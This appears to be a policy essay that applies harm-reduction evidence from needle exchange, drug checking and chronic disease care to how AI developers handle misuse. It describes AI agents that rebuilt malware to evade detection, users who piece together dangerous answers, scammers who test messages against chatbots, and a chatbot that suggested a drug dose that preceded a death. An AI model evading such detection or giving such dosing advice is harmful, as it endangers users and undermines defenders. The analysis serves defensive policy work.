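Studies of needle exchange and hepatitis C disagree, and some results could be read as evidence that the programmes cause the disease. Davis, Daily and colleagues (2017), in *Needle exchange programs for the prevention of hepatitis C virus infection*, found six suitable studies. Four followed people over time and reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly two groups become infected. In their pooled results, programme users had about twice the risk of non-users (2.05, with an interval from 1.39 to 3.03). The other two reported odds ratios, which pooled to 0.51, or about half the odds of infection for users. The interval ran from 0.05 to 5.15, so that result is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a large increase.

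The doubling is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four studies behind it did not adjust for other differences between visitors and non-visitors, which can be large. Suppose that people who choose to attend inject often and in chaotic conditions, so they would face a 20% yearly risk without the programme, while everyone else faces 5%. If the programme halves its visitors' risk to 10%, a researcher who compares the two groups will still find that visitors have twice the risk of non-visitors.

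In the 1990s, studies in Montreal and Vancouver linked attending needle exchanges to a higher risk of HIV, probably because the exchanges attracted people who were already at higher risk. Many visitors injected cocaine, which people inject more often than heroin. Other people who injected drugs could get clean syringes from pharmacies, which may have left the exchanges with those at highest risk. The programmes also gave out too few syringes. Follow-up studies after the programmes expanded found either no such increase or a fall in HIV. AI developers could easily misjudge a safety message in the same way by comparing users who received it with users who did not, because the message goes to people whose requests already looked dangerous.

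Platt and colleagues conducted a larger review of 28 studies, none of them randomised, for Cochrane, which is known for its careful reviews of medical evidence. High coverage from needle programmes alone had no clear overall effect on the risk of hepatitis C infection (risk ratio 0.79, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.61). It was associated with a 76% lower risk in Europe, but with a slightly higher risk in North America that could easily be chance. *Global review quantifies impacts of progress in reducing hepatitis C risks*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, helps explain the difference. European studies tended to measure whether people had a sterile syringe for every injection, while North American studies often measured how frequently people attended a programme, and someone who attends every week can still run out of syringes.

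The Cochrane review found firmer evidence for opioid substitution treatment, in which people take a prescribed opioid such as methadone by mouth and so inject less. This treatment alone halved the risk of hepatitis C. Combined with needle programmes, it reduced the risk by 74%, although that estimate came from only three studies and the confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.07 to 0.89. In the formula above, sterile syringes replace borrowed ones and treatment reduces the number of injections, so using both makes sense when even a few borrowed syringes are dangerous.

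### Did American programmes increase overdose deaths?

Packham used the difference-in-differences method to study 86 programmes that opened in 79 counties across the United States between 2009 and 2016, comparing those counties with others that had no programme. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2% after an opening, or about one case per county per year. Deaths involving opioids rose by 21.6%, or two to three per county per year. The increase in deaths was largest in rural and poor counties and in places where programmes opened after fentanyl, an extremely strong synthetic opioid, had spread.

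If Packham is right, those programmes increased total harm, since two or three deaths are worse than one HIV infection that drugs can control. She suggests that free equipment makes injecting cheaper, that a programme introduces drug users to one another and to new suppliers, and that it may signal that the police will be more lenient. She had little direct evidence for any of these explanations. At one programme in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1% of clients accepted a referral to treatment, which suggests that it wasn't getting many people off drugs.

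The journalist Siegel (2022) objected in *Blame Overdoses on Syringe Programs?* that her paper contradicted 30 years of data. That is a reason for caution, but most of the earlier research came from before fentanyl, when an extra injection was much less likely to kill. McKenna objected more specifically, in *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*, that the study left out programmes that opened and then closed, missed unofficial ones that were already operating, and could not distinguish programmes by the services they offered.

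Leaving out closed programmes probably matters little, since Packham could find only two. McKenna's point about fentanyl is stronger. Fentanyl reached different places at different times, and if local health workers expected it and opened a programme in response, deaths would rise after the opening even if the programme had no effect. Packham shows that deaths in the two groups of counties followed similar trends before the programmes opened, and she controls for events that affected a whole state in a given year, but fentanyl could still have reached a particular county at about the same time as the programme.

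Her result still deserves to be taken seriously. She ran the analysis in 105 ways, and opioid deaths rose in every one. The rise was significant at the 5% level in 76 of them. The fall in HIV, which her critics accept, was less robust. McKenna's reply is a commentary and does not reanalyse the data.

Programmes have also changed since. Packham put the share offering naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, at just over half. In 2021 more than 90% of American programmes gave it out and taught people how to respond to an overdose, according to *State and Local Syringe Distribution Laws*. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Colorado Anschutz projected that cutting federal funding for the programmes would raise overdose deaths by up to 6.9%. That figure comes from a simulation that depends on assumptions about what the programmes do, so it cannot settle the argument with Packham.

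A programme can achieve its goal and still do harm elsewhere. The people who designed needle exchange wanted to prevent viral infections, and counting infections was a reasonable way to judge it for decades, until the drug supply changed. An AI developer who offers a safer option also has to keep tracking harms that the option was never meant to affect.

### Looking for the AI equivalent

A sterile syringe lets people inject drugs without the risk of catching a virus from a used needle. An AI equivalent would have to give users most of what they want while leaving out the harmful part.

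OpenAI's "safe completions", introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, come fairly close to a needle exchange. Until then, OpenAI had mostly trained its models either to help or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. That works poorly for questions that honest and dishonest people ask in the same words, such as how much current it takes to ignite a firework. Safe completions training focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of guessing what the user intends.

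During training, the model's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. Detailed instructions that break the safety rules earn nothing, however useful they are. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it doesn't help. The model can earn more by explaining the general principle, leaving out the dangerous specifics and suggesting a safe way to proceed, such as following the manufacturer's instructions. OpenAI reported that models trained this way were more helpful and gave fewer unsafe answers to ambiguous questions, and that their remaining mistakes were less serious.

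The last result matters most for harm reduction, because it means that each failure does less damage, not only that there are fewer failures. But OpenAI was grading answers, so nobody knows how much real-world harm the change prevented. The method also does nothing about the Cambodian scammers, because the translations they asked for are harmless in themselves. A patient user might also combine several limited answers into something the model would not give all at once.

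### Pharmacists and chatbots

Needle exchange is a better model for questions about drugs, because the person asking is usually the person at risk. In May 2025 Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, and asked whether Xanax would ease his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous but then suggested a dose. He died hours later with both drugs and alcohol in his system. His parents sued OpenAI in 2026.

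A company could try to avoid such lawsuits by making its chatbot refuse every question about drugs. The argument against doing so draws on the duties American courts have developed for pharmacists, who also advise people who may take dangerous substances regardless. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a pharmacy's computer flagged that a customer was allergic to the drug she had been prescribed, and the pharmacist overrode the alert. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with such information has a duty to warn the patient or her doctor. In *Cottam v. CVS* (2002), a pharmacy gave a customer a leaflet that left out a serious side effect. The Massachusetts court held that a pharmacy that takes on the task of informing patients must do it properly. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), Indiana's Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling prescriptions for a dangerous drug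 when the patient is using it much too fast.

By analogy, a chatbot that knew what Nelson had taken should have refused to suggest a dose and explained why the combination could stop his breathing. It should also have told him that nausea might already be a sign of danger and given him the number for poison control. Chatbots should also notice when a user's questions become more dangerous over several months. They should keep answering ordinary questions about risks and interactions, because people they turn away may ask a forum or a friend who knows less.

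That last step is plausible but lacks evidence. Nobody has published a study of where people go after a chatbot refuses to discuss drugs, or whether they come to more harm than people who get an answer. Needle exchange had little evidence at first too, but its mechanism was simpler because a clean needle cannot carry someone else's virus. A chatbot can give advice that sounds careful but is wrong. A pharmacist, by comparison, works from a doctor's prescription and can look at the customer.

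Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, apply the same thinking to medicine. They argue that banning chatbots in hospitals would be impractical and would push staff to use them in secret. In one example, a specialist stumped by a rare case types the details into a public chatbot on a personal phone. Those details might identify the patient, and the specialist may have broken privacy law. A hospital could instead provide a secure, approved model and require clinicians to check its output.

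The approved model works like a sterile syringe, since it does the doctor's task without exposing the patient's records. Checking the output is harder to supply, because it takes time and people turn to chatbots when they are short of it. In another example, a rushed doctor signs a summary that wrongly lists a discontinued drug, and the patient ends up back in hospital. Moëll and Sand Aronsson invented these cases to illustrate risks, and they do not test whether their rules would prevent such harm.

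### When somebody else gets hurt

Needle exchanges can work without threats because the people who use them also want to avoid HIV. A scammer makes his money from his victims' losses, so if a developer offered him a version of his message that was less likely to take someone's savings, he would reject it and write a more effective one.

Consent also matters. People who inject drugs have at least some say over the risks they take, even if addiction limits their choice, and the programme helps them on their own terms. A clinic can accept continued injecting for the sake of its patient, but a developer who accepts continued fraud does so at the expense of victims who never had a chance to object. The developer would also find it hard to defend a service that helped people steal from strangers, even if they stole slightly less as a result.

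Similarly, the rules courts made to protect pharmacy customers may do little for people those customers hurt. In *Sanchez v. Wal-Mart* (2009), a woman driving under the influence of prescription drugs hit two men, killing one. Authorities had warned pharmacies that she was obtaining very large quantities, but the Nevada Supreme Court held that the pharmacies owed no duty to the men.

Needle exchange also protects other people, but it does so by helping visitors protect themselves. A visitor who avoids HIV cannot pass it on to a sexual partner or to the next user of a syringe. A programme to reduce fraud or harassment would instead have to persuade people to give up something they want for a stranger's sake.

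Some programmes try this, and the best-studied ones deal with people who search online for sexual images of children. In 2022 Jeremy Prichard and colleagues published a randomised experiment with a decoy website that advertised "barely legal" pornography, which is lawful but close to material that is not. Of the visitors who saw no warning, 27% turned back before entering, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one, depending on the wording. Messages about the law and the risk of being traced worked better than messages about harm.

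A larger test took place on Pornhub's British site. When people searched for terms linked to child abuse, the site showed them a warning, and from March 2022 a chatbot also offered them confidential help. Researchers at the University of Tasmania found that these searches fell during the project, and that in 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, the user did not appear to search for such material again. However, the project had no randomised comparison group, and the researchers could not see whether people kept searching elsewhere. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 visits to the help service's website, or roughly one for every 5,700 appearances.

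Warnings may also work for some computer crime. From late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts to warn young people that it is illegal to pay for attacks that knock websites offline. Ben Collier and colleagues at the University of Cambridge found that the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Police were also taking other action at the time, so the adverts may not explain all of the difference.

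These programmes show that talking to potential offenders can protect other people, so the objection does not rule out every kind of engagement. But none of the programmes gives people a safer way to offend. They interrupt people, warn them of the risks they are taking and offer some of them help. They seem to work mainly on people who are curious, impulsive or afraid of getting caught, rather than on professional scammers, who already know that what they do is illegal.

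### Where safer options make sense for AI

Safer options make the most sense when the user bears the risk, as with questions about drugs. They can also work when the user wants to protect the person at risk. A doctor who uses a chatbot carelessly can injure a patient, but the doctor doesn't want that and is accountable if it happens.

Despite the objection, the case for offering safer options also holds for ambiguous technical questions. Most people who ask them are probably honest, and a limited answer helps them more than a refusal would. It also gives a dishonest user less help than full instructions would. The case weakens as the possible harm grows, and for the most dangerous knowledge a developer may have to refuse nearly everyone or restrict access to vetted users.

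The experience with warnings suggests a third use, with people who have not yet decided to hurt anyone. A teenager who asks a model for a fake nude picture of a classmate may not know that it is a crime or have thought about what it would do to her. The model should refuse, but it can also tell him both of those things. If a teenager wants to break into a school's network, the model could point him to practice systems that security trainers build for people to attack legally. That is closer to a real substitute, because he would get the challenge and the skills without harming anyone, though he might later use those skills on a real target. No published trial has tested whether such replies from a chatbot change what people do next. A developer could run one fairly cheaply by randomly varying the wording of its model's refusals.

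The needle exchange approach does not carry over to organised fraud, because a scam operation wants the victim's money and no safer product will provide that. The people typing the messages may be a partial exception, since some of those in the Poipet network were possibly prisoners. A model that detected signs of captivity could show them how to reach an anti-trafficking organisation, but it would need to be careful because their bosses might be reading the screen.

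## Warning people about what is circulating: the drug checking evidence

Needle exchanges give people safer equipment, while drug checking services tell them what their drugs contain. Warnings suit AI misuse better than safer products do, because a warning can go to the potential victim, who wants to avoid the harm. AI developers already issue such warnings in threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped. The drug checking evidence suggests that people often act on a warning about a drug they already have, but the evidence that this reduces deaths is much weaker.

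### From sample to result

Drug checking has existed in some form since the 1960s, and at least 26 countries have used it. In one of the newest trials, the Australian state of New South Wales ran a free service at 12 music festivals between March 2025 and February 2026. *Evaluation of the New South Wales Music Festival Drug Checking Trial* (Cairns, Raubenheimer and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Visitors handed over a small sample and said what they thought it was. Chemists identified the main ingredients with infrared light, which each substance absorbs in its own pattern. They also used chemicals that change colour and paper strips that react to very strong opioids. Results took less than an hour, and half of all visits ended within 19 minutes.

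A peer worker, someone who has used drugs themselves, then talked the visitor through the result and gave advice on dose, heat and mixing drugs. Nobody confiscated anything, but visitors could drop unwanted drugs into a bin. If the portable equipment could not identify a sample, a laboratory tested it after the festival, but the visitor never heard the result because the service was anonymous.

A drug checking service tells people what is in the samples they bring, shows health officials what is circulating, and starts conversations with people who might never visit a clinic. It could do any one of these well and the others badly.

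### What people do with a surprising result

*Drug checking services for people who use drugs* (Maghsoudi, Tanguay and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 90 studies. Only 31 looked at the effect on behaviour, and 79 of the 90 were cross-sectional, meaning they collected data at a single point in time. Much of the evidence is therefore about what people say they will do. In New South Wales, among visitors whose sample contained only something unexpected, 30% said they would discard it, 7.5% said they would not use it and 37.5% said they would take less.

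The criminologist Fiona Measham had a stronger measure at a festival in 2016, where she ran the first British drug checking service open to the public. Staff offered to take any more of the drug that visitors had with them and pass it to the police for destruction, so they could count what people gave up. *Drug safety testing, disposals and dealing in an English field* (Measham, 2019) reports that 30 of the 45 visitors who learned that their drug was not what the seller had claimed (67%) handed over more of their supply, compared with 15 of the 164 whose drug was as described (9%).

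That is a large difference in observed behaviour, and the count may be too low, since some people had probably left their supply in a tent and would throw it away there. But the count measures whether people act on information, not how much harm they avoid. Some of the samples that were not as sold were plaster of Paris or brown sugar. Giving up a fake pill is sensible but does not save a life, and the owner may buy a real one or drink more instead.

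Measham's team also sent visitors a survey three months after the service ran at three English festivals in 2017, to find out what they did once they had left (Measham and Turnbull, 2021, *Intentions, actions and outcomes*). Of people whose drug was not as expected, 50% had said at the festival that they were getting rid of it, and 53% of those who answered the survey recalled doing so, according to RMIT's *New evidence of positive outcomes from festival drug checking*.

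The close match is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. Only 130 of the 1,482 people who had spoken for their groups completed the survey, and those who had followed the advice may have been more willing to reply. The surveys were also anonymous, so the researchers could compare only the two groups' averages and could not check whether any particular person had kept a promise.

Most samples are what the buyer expected (89% in New South Wales), so there is a risk that a service mainly reassures people. The English surveys offer some evidence against this. Among people whose drug was as expected, 38% said they would take a smaller dose and 42% later recalled doing so. Advice about strength may explain why, since a pill can be genuine ecstasy and still contain a dangerous amount.

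### People who avoid other services

The evidence that drug checking reaches new people is fairly strong, because it does not depend on what visitors do later. *Who uses drug checking services?* (Measham and Simmons, 2022) studied 4,240 visitors at seven English festivals in 2018 and found that 95% had never used a health service about alcohol or drugs. Both researchers were unpaid staff of The Loop, which ran the service. The independent evaluators in New South Wales also found that 69% of visitors had never discussed drugs with a health or harm reduction professional.

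The conversation seldom led to further care. Two people asked for a referral in the 2016 pilot, and about 6% did in 2017. Most festival visitors may not need treatment, so this is not necessarily a failure, but it means the advice has to work in one sitting.

### Overdoses and deaths

There is little evidence that people who act on a test result overdose less often, though we would expect them to. Maghsoudi and colleagues, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Checking Services*, report only one study that linked people's intentions to their health. At a supervised injection site in Canada, people were much more likely to plan a smaller dose when a check found fentanyl, and those who planned one had 59% lower odds of overdosing (odds ratio 0.41, interval 0.18 to 0.89). People who plan smaller doses may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

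Fentanyl test strips, which people can use at home, allow a larger comparison. Vickers-Smith, Gelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Fentanyl Test Strip Use and Overdose Risk Reduction Behaviors*, followed 732 people who used drugs in Kentucky, New York and Ohio for four weeks. Those who had recently used strips took more precautions, such as keeping naloxone nearby, scoring 7.4 on a 15-point scale compared with 6.5 for everyone else. Yet their daily risk of a nonfatal overdose was about twice as high. They were also more likely to inject and to use fentanyl. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the risk ratio fell to 1.20, with an interval from 0.70 to 2.06, which is compatible with either a moderate benefit or a serious harm.

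The adjustment may also have hidden a benefit, because it included the precautions score. If strips prevent overdoses by making people more careful, comparing equally careful people removes much of that effect. The study could not measure deaths, because participants were anonymous and nobody could tell whether those who stopped responding had died.

Test strips are also less useful where fentanyl is widespread. About 70% of the people in the study had used fentanyl in the past month, and many of them would have learned nothing new from a positive result. A negative result can reassure people too much. *Testing the test strips* (Halifax, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the strips examined in a laboratory reacted to fentanyl and eleven related drugs, but a drug that tests negative may still contain something else that is dangerous. In *I wasn’t scared of the dope I had anymore* (Fadanelli,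 Jahangir and colleagues, 2026), an interview study in rural Kentucky, the person quoted in the title was no longer scared because they could test their own drugs, which may be good or bad for them depending on what they do with that confidence.

Hospital figures look better for festival services but are hard to interpret. At the New South Wales festivals, 2.3 people a day went to hospital because of drugs, compared with 4.4 the year before and 2.9 the year before that. There were too few cases for a statistical test. The government had also chosen the festivals partly for their bad records, including recent deaths. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one even without intervention. Ambulance transfers fell from 3.5 a day to 2.0, but they had been 1.9 two years earlier.

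Drug-related hospital admissions fell from 19 to one at the 2016 festival Measham studied, but that study also had no control group. Nobody died there, but only six people died from drugs at all British festivals that year, a record high, so most festivals would have had no deaths with or without a testing tent. In New South Wales, the coroner was still investigating two deaths when the evaluation appeared, so Cairns and colleagues could not compare deaths either.

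### From one pill to a public alert

The case for drug checking as an early warning is stronger. The New South Wales government already learned about dangerous drugs from hospital patients and police seizures. At the trial festivals, the checking service supplied 1,475 samples, compared with 16 from hospital patients and 194 from police seizures. The service was also faster and did not depend on someone falling ill first. The state issued ten public drug warnings during the trial. Drug checking contributed to eight and was the only source for seven, most of them about ecstasy tablets with very high doses.

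Officials had to decide how certain to be before issuing a warning. They issued high-dose warnings based on festival results alone, because a chemist on site can weigh a tablet and estimate its purity. When the equipment could identify only the family of drug in a tablet, they waited for the laboratory to identify the specific drug. The two warnings that did not draw on drug checking were about opioids in counterfeit painkillers and in cocaine. Festival testing had missed these opioids, which are among the deadliest contaminants, perhaps because the people at risk were not at the festivals.

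A warning can also fail to reach people in other countries. In December 2014 the Dutch national testing service found a dangerous stimulant in pink pills with a Superman logo, sold as ecstasy. The authorities broadcast an alert on national television, and Measham reports that nobody in the Netherlands died. Within a fortnight of the alert, four people in Britain had died after taking similar pills. One episode cannot prove that the broadcast saved lives, but the same warning could have helped the people who died in Britain.

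The European Union has had an early warning system for new drugs since 1997. When a laboratory in one country identifies an unfamiliar substance, it tells a national centre, which checks the report and sends it to the EU's drugs agency in Lisbon. The agency notifies the other countries and describes the substance so their laboratories know what to look for. It then collects further reports of seizures, poisonings and deaths, and can issue a warning or begin a formal assessment that may lead to an EU-wide ban. Each country decides what to tell its own public. Britain belonged to the network in 2014, so membership alone did not get a warning to the people who had the pills.

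### What AI threat reports share

An AI developer can also see a danger before the people it threatens do, because it may catch an offender who is still preparing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involve hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which here means covertly using one model's answers to train a rival model.

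The company bans the accounts involved and uses what it learns to improve its safeguards. It also publishes the attackers' methods and lists of indicators, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders can look for in their own systems. It shares more in private with governments and other companies when it thinks this is appropriate. It sometimes publishes less, as with its five biological cases, where it withheld the names of the institutions, countries and organisms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

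Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. A reader who treated them as a representative sample would probably overestimate spying and underestimate ordinary fraud. Cairns and colleagues could calculate that 8% of samples held something unexpected because chemists recorded every sample, and even that figure covers only the drugs people chose to bring. A threat report is more like a doctor's account of unusual patients. It can show that a kind of misuse happens, which is often enough to justify a warning, but it can't show how common that misuse is.

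### How long a warning lasts

A pill does not change after testing, so a warning about a batch stays true until people have used the batch up. Dealers hear the warnings too, but that may help. Two visitors to the 2016 festival planned to take their drugs back to the dealer to complain or ask for a refund. Measham suggests that such complaints could make dealers more accountable to regular customers. Warnings about hacking tools can go out of date, because a hacker who learns that defenders can recognise his tools will make them harder to recognise.

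One group in Anthropic's report had automated the work of evading detection. Anthropic links the group to Russian state espionage and says it targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its malicious software. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the software until the product no longer recognised it. Each new detection used to gain defenders time, because the attackers had to rework their software themselves. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get around detections faster than defenders can produce them.

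A simple model shows why speed matters so much. Suppose an offender makes a attacks a day and a warning lets defenders block a share b of them. Defenders need d days to put the warning to use, and the offender changes his methods after T days. The number of attacks blocked is

a × b × (T − d)

or zero if T is smaller than d. With ten attacks a day, 80% of them blocked and five days to act, a warning that stays good for 30 days stops 200 attacks. If the offender changes after six days, it stops eight. If he changes after four, the defenders have done the work for nothing. These numbers are invented, and real offenders don't change everything at once, but the model shows that a warning can be accurate and still useless.

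Defenders can shorten d by having their systems load new indicators automatically. Developers can lengthen T by telling defenders privately before they tell the public, although a warning shared with hundreds of companies may not stay secret. It also helps to describe things that are hard to change, such as a group's whole way of working, rather than things that are easy to replace, such as an internet address. The espionage group could rebuild its software quickly, but Microsoft's security researchers had already published an account of one of its main methods in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did.

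Some warnings remain useful even after the offender reads them. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key, a code that lets software use an AI model at the owner's expense, and ran attacks with it for about three weeks. An owner who hears about the theft can cancel the key, and it will stop working even if the thief has read the warning. Repairing a flaw in a program has the same effect. The offender can look for another key or flaw, but disguising himself won't make the old one usable again.

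### Who can act on an AI warning

Lists of indicators suit security teams, which can search for an attacker's traces and block them. A bank can stop a payment if it knows which account a scammer is using, but a description of how scammers write their messages will not help it much. Ordinary people can do little with indicators or account details. They need to hear that someone has targeted them, or that the message on their phone is probably a fraud.

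Warnings cannot protect everyone. Anthropic found that a subscriber, probably a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service, had used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so banning his account did not switch it off. It also covered all three of the country's mobile networks, so a Malian who read about it could not escape it by switching networks.

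The closest equivalent to drug checking is pasting a suspicious message into a chatbot and asking whether it is a scam, as people already do with ChatGPT. The person asking has a sample, a reason to want the truth and an easy way to act on it. Measham's results give some reason to expect that people would listen, since a bad result about their own drugs made them far more likely to hand over the rest. But the comparison is imperfect, because a scammer can test his message on the same chatbot and rewrite it until it passes.

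General alerts may work too, though the evidence is still self-reported. Maghsoudi and colleagues cite surveys of 1,533 partygoers in Colombia, most of whom said that alerts from drug checking services had affected their behaviour.

Anthropic's report records what the company found, stopped and passed on, but does not test whether the recipients were safer as a result. Passing on a list of indicators is like telling a festival visitor what is in the pill. To show a benefit, somebody would have to track what happens after the warning, as drug researchers have begun to do. A bank could count the payments it stopped because of a warning and check how many were fraudulent. A developer could go further by sending its warnings to some banks a few days before others and comparing their customers' losses, though it would have to justify the delay to customers of the banks that waited.

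## Long-term management of repeat misuse: the chronic disease evidence

A warning or ban deals with one episode of misuse, but some of the people responsible will return within days. Clinics that treat diabetes, asthma or high blood pressure have a similar problem with returning symptoms, and many now plan for relapse instead of waiting for it. Trials show that this helps patients modestly. The best evidence on misuse comes from police action against websites that sell cyberattacks. The effect of each round of enforcement wore off within about three months.

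### The Chronic Care Model

Health systems built for emergencies tend to treat patients with chronic illnesses when something goes wrong, then not check on them until the next crisis. In the 1990s Edward Wagner, a doctor at Group Health Cooperative in Seattle, and his colleagues developed an alternative called the Chronic Care Model. The systematic review *Effectiveness of chronic care models* traces many current programmes for managing chronic disease to that work.

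The model has six elements. The last column of the table is a rough translation for a company that runs an AI model.

| Element | In a diabetes clinic | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical information systems | A register of all patients, with test results and missed appointments | Records that link a new account to earlier bans |
| Delivery system design | A nurse calls patients in for planned check-ups | Investigators look for a banned group at set intervals |
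| Decision support | Guidelines on when to add a second drug | Rules on when to restrict, ban or report a user |
| Self-management support | Patients learn to test their own blood | No equivalent for a committed offender |
| Community resources | Exercise classes and patient groups | Banks, phone companies and other developers |
| Healthcare organisation | Managers who pay for long-term care | Executives who fund the work between scandals |

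A patient register lets a nurse find and call everyone who has gone six months without a blood test, so the clinic doesn't see only the patients who turn up on their own. Treatment goes up in steps. Someone with type 2 diabetes might start with diet and exercise, add a tablet if blood sugar stays high, and move on to insulin if tablets stop working. Tests at planned visits trigger each step, so treatment can change before the patient has an emergency.

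*A Meta-analysis of Interventions to Improve Care for Chronic Illnesses* (Tsai et al., 2005) pooled 112 controlled studies of programmes for asthma, heart failure, depression and diabetes that used at least one of the six elements. For outcomes that either happened or didn't, such as a return to hospital, the programmes cut the risk by 16% (risk ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). If 25 out of 100 patients would otherwise have returned to hospital, about 21 would return under such a programme. Diabetes patients' HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.30 to 0.47 percentage points lower. Quality of life improved for people with heart failure or depression, but not clearly for those with asthma.

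No single element was essential, and programmes with more elements did no better than those with fewer. Redesigned appointments and self-management support had the clearest effects. Decision support improved the care doctors gave but did not significantly improve patients' health. Clinical information systems, which include registers, had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because few studies had tried them.

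A register is probably the easiest element for an AI company to build, since it already keeps account records, but the evidence for it is weak. Self-management support has some of the best evidence, but it has no equivalent when the user being managed is a thief. Still, a company could expect some benefit without having all six elements in place.

The studies did not test the whole model, and nearly half of the programmes used only one element of it. There were also signs that unfavourable results from the heart failure studies had gone unpublished. Tsai and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit came from the energy of the people running the trials, which an ordinary clinic may lack.

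### Is relapse in addiction like relapse in asthma?

The argument for treating addiction as a chronic disease comes from *Drug Dependence, a Chronic Medical Illness* (McLellan, Lewis and colleagues, 2000). Between 40% and 60% of patients treated for alcohol or drug dependence return to active use within a year of leaving treatment, and many doctors took this as proof that treatment does not work. McLellan and colleagues compared addiction with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and asthma, and concluded that relapse rates were similar. For high blood pressure and asthma, the figure usually quoted is 50% to 70% of patients a year whose symptoms return badly enough to need more care.

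If a patient's blood pressure rises after he stops taking his pills, his doctor concludes that the pills were working, but if a drinker relapses after leaving a clinic, people conclude that the clinic failed. McLellan and colleagues blame the habit of treating addiction once, as if it were curable, and then discharging the patient. They want doctors to continue treatment and monitoring, and insurers to pay for both.

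McLellan and colleagues answer the objection that people choose to take drugs by arguing that choices matter in other illnesses too. Some men inherit a sensitivity to salt that can lead to high blood pressure, but whether it does depends partly on how much salt they eat. Addiction is also partly inherited. In twin studies, genes account for about a third of the variation in heroin dependence among men and just over half of the variation in alcohol dependence, compared with a quarter to a half for high blood pressure.

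That answers the claim that choice rules out illness, but a drinker can turn down a particular drink if the reason is good enough, while nobody can lower their blood pressure just by deciding to. Another of the critics' arguments is harder to answer. The psychologist Gene Heyman has pointed to population surveys in which most people who were once dependent on a drug had stopped, usually without treatment. Clinics mostly see the people who couldn't stop. The relapse figures also measure different things, since any return to drug use counts as a relapse, while asthma counts only when it is bad enough to need a doctor.

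If addiction responded to chronic care as diabetes does, patients who got such care should do better, but in one trial they did not. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes the trial, which randomly assigned 563 people finishing detoxification either to usual primary care or to a team of a nurse, a social worker, a general physician and a psychiatrist. After a year, about 40% of each group were abstaining from heavy drinking, opioids and stimulants. In another trial, primary care patients taking an opioid substitute did no better with more frequent dispensing and more intensive support. *The Continuing Care Model of Substance Use Treatment* still recommends planned follow-up, usually at lower intensity than the first treatment, as do other specialists. There is good reason to expect relapse, but that does not show that a particular programme prevents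 it.

AI developers can judge a measure by its effects while it is in force, as McLellan and colleagues do. They don't need to decide whether addiction is a disease, let alone fraud, to do this. Heyman's point also applies, because a company's investigators spend their time on offenders who come back and so may overestimate how many do.

### From one ban to a cycle

A developer working like a chronic disease clinic would detect misuse, grade its severity, respond in steps, watch for the offender's return and adjust its methods. Companies already do parts of this. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into networks, steal data and work out how much ransom to demand. He may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services. Anthropic banned his accounts, began building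 a detector for that kind of activity, added a second detection method to its routine checks and shared technical indicators with partners. The changes to detection are an adjustment in the clinical sense, because the company used what it learned from this case to change how it looks for later ones.

A developer could start by blocking a single request, then limit the account to low-risk work until the user proves who they are, then ban the account, and then go to the police. The first step should depend on how severe the misuse is. If someone is extorting a hospital, the developer should not begin with a warning, just as a doctor would not begin with dietary advice for a diabetic patient in a coma.

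*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) shows that grading is harder than it sounds. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. These were only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because there was enough detail to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Offenders who did little, or who hid it well, are therefore probably underrepresented.

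Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About two-thirds (560) used it to write malicious software, and a similar share wanted help hiding their files or code from detection. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network they had already broken into. Four in five had misused Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed and the actual or possible damage. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that an account that had built working malware would get attention even if nobody had found a victim yet. The drawback is that a high score means the case is worrying, not that an attack is likely to succeed.

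The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If investigators became better at spotting serious offenders, the share would go up even if offenders had not changed. But what the accounts were doing also changed. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that use of the model to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while use for phishing, a common way of getting in, fell by 8.6%. Those changes are small compared with the rise in the risk scores, so they support a real increase but don't show how large it was.

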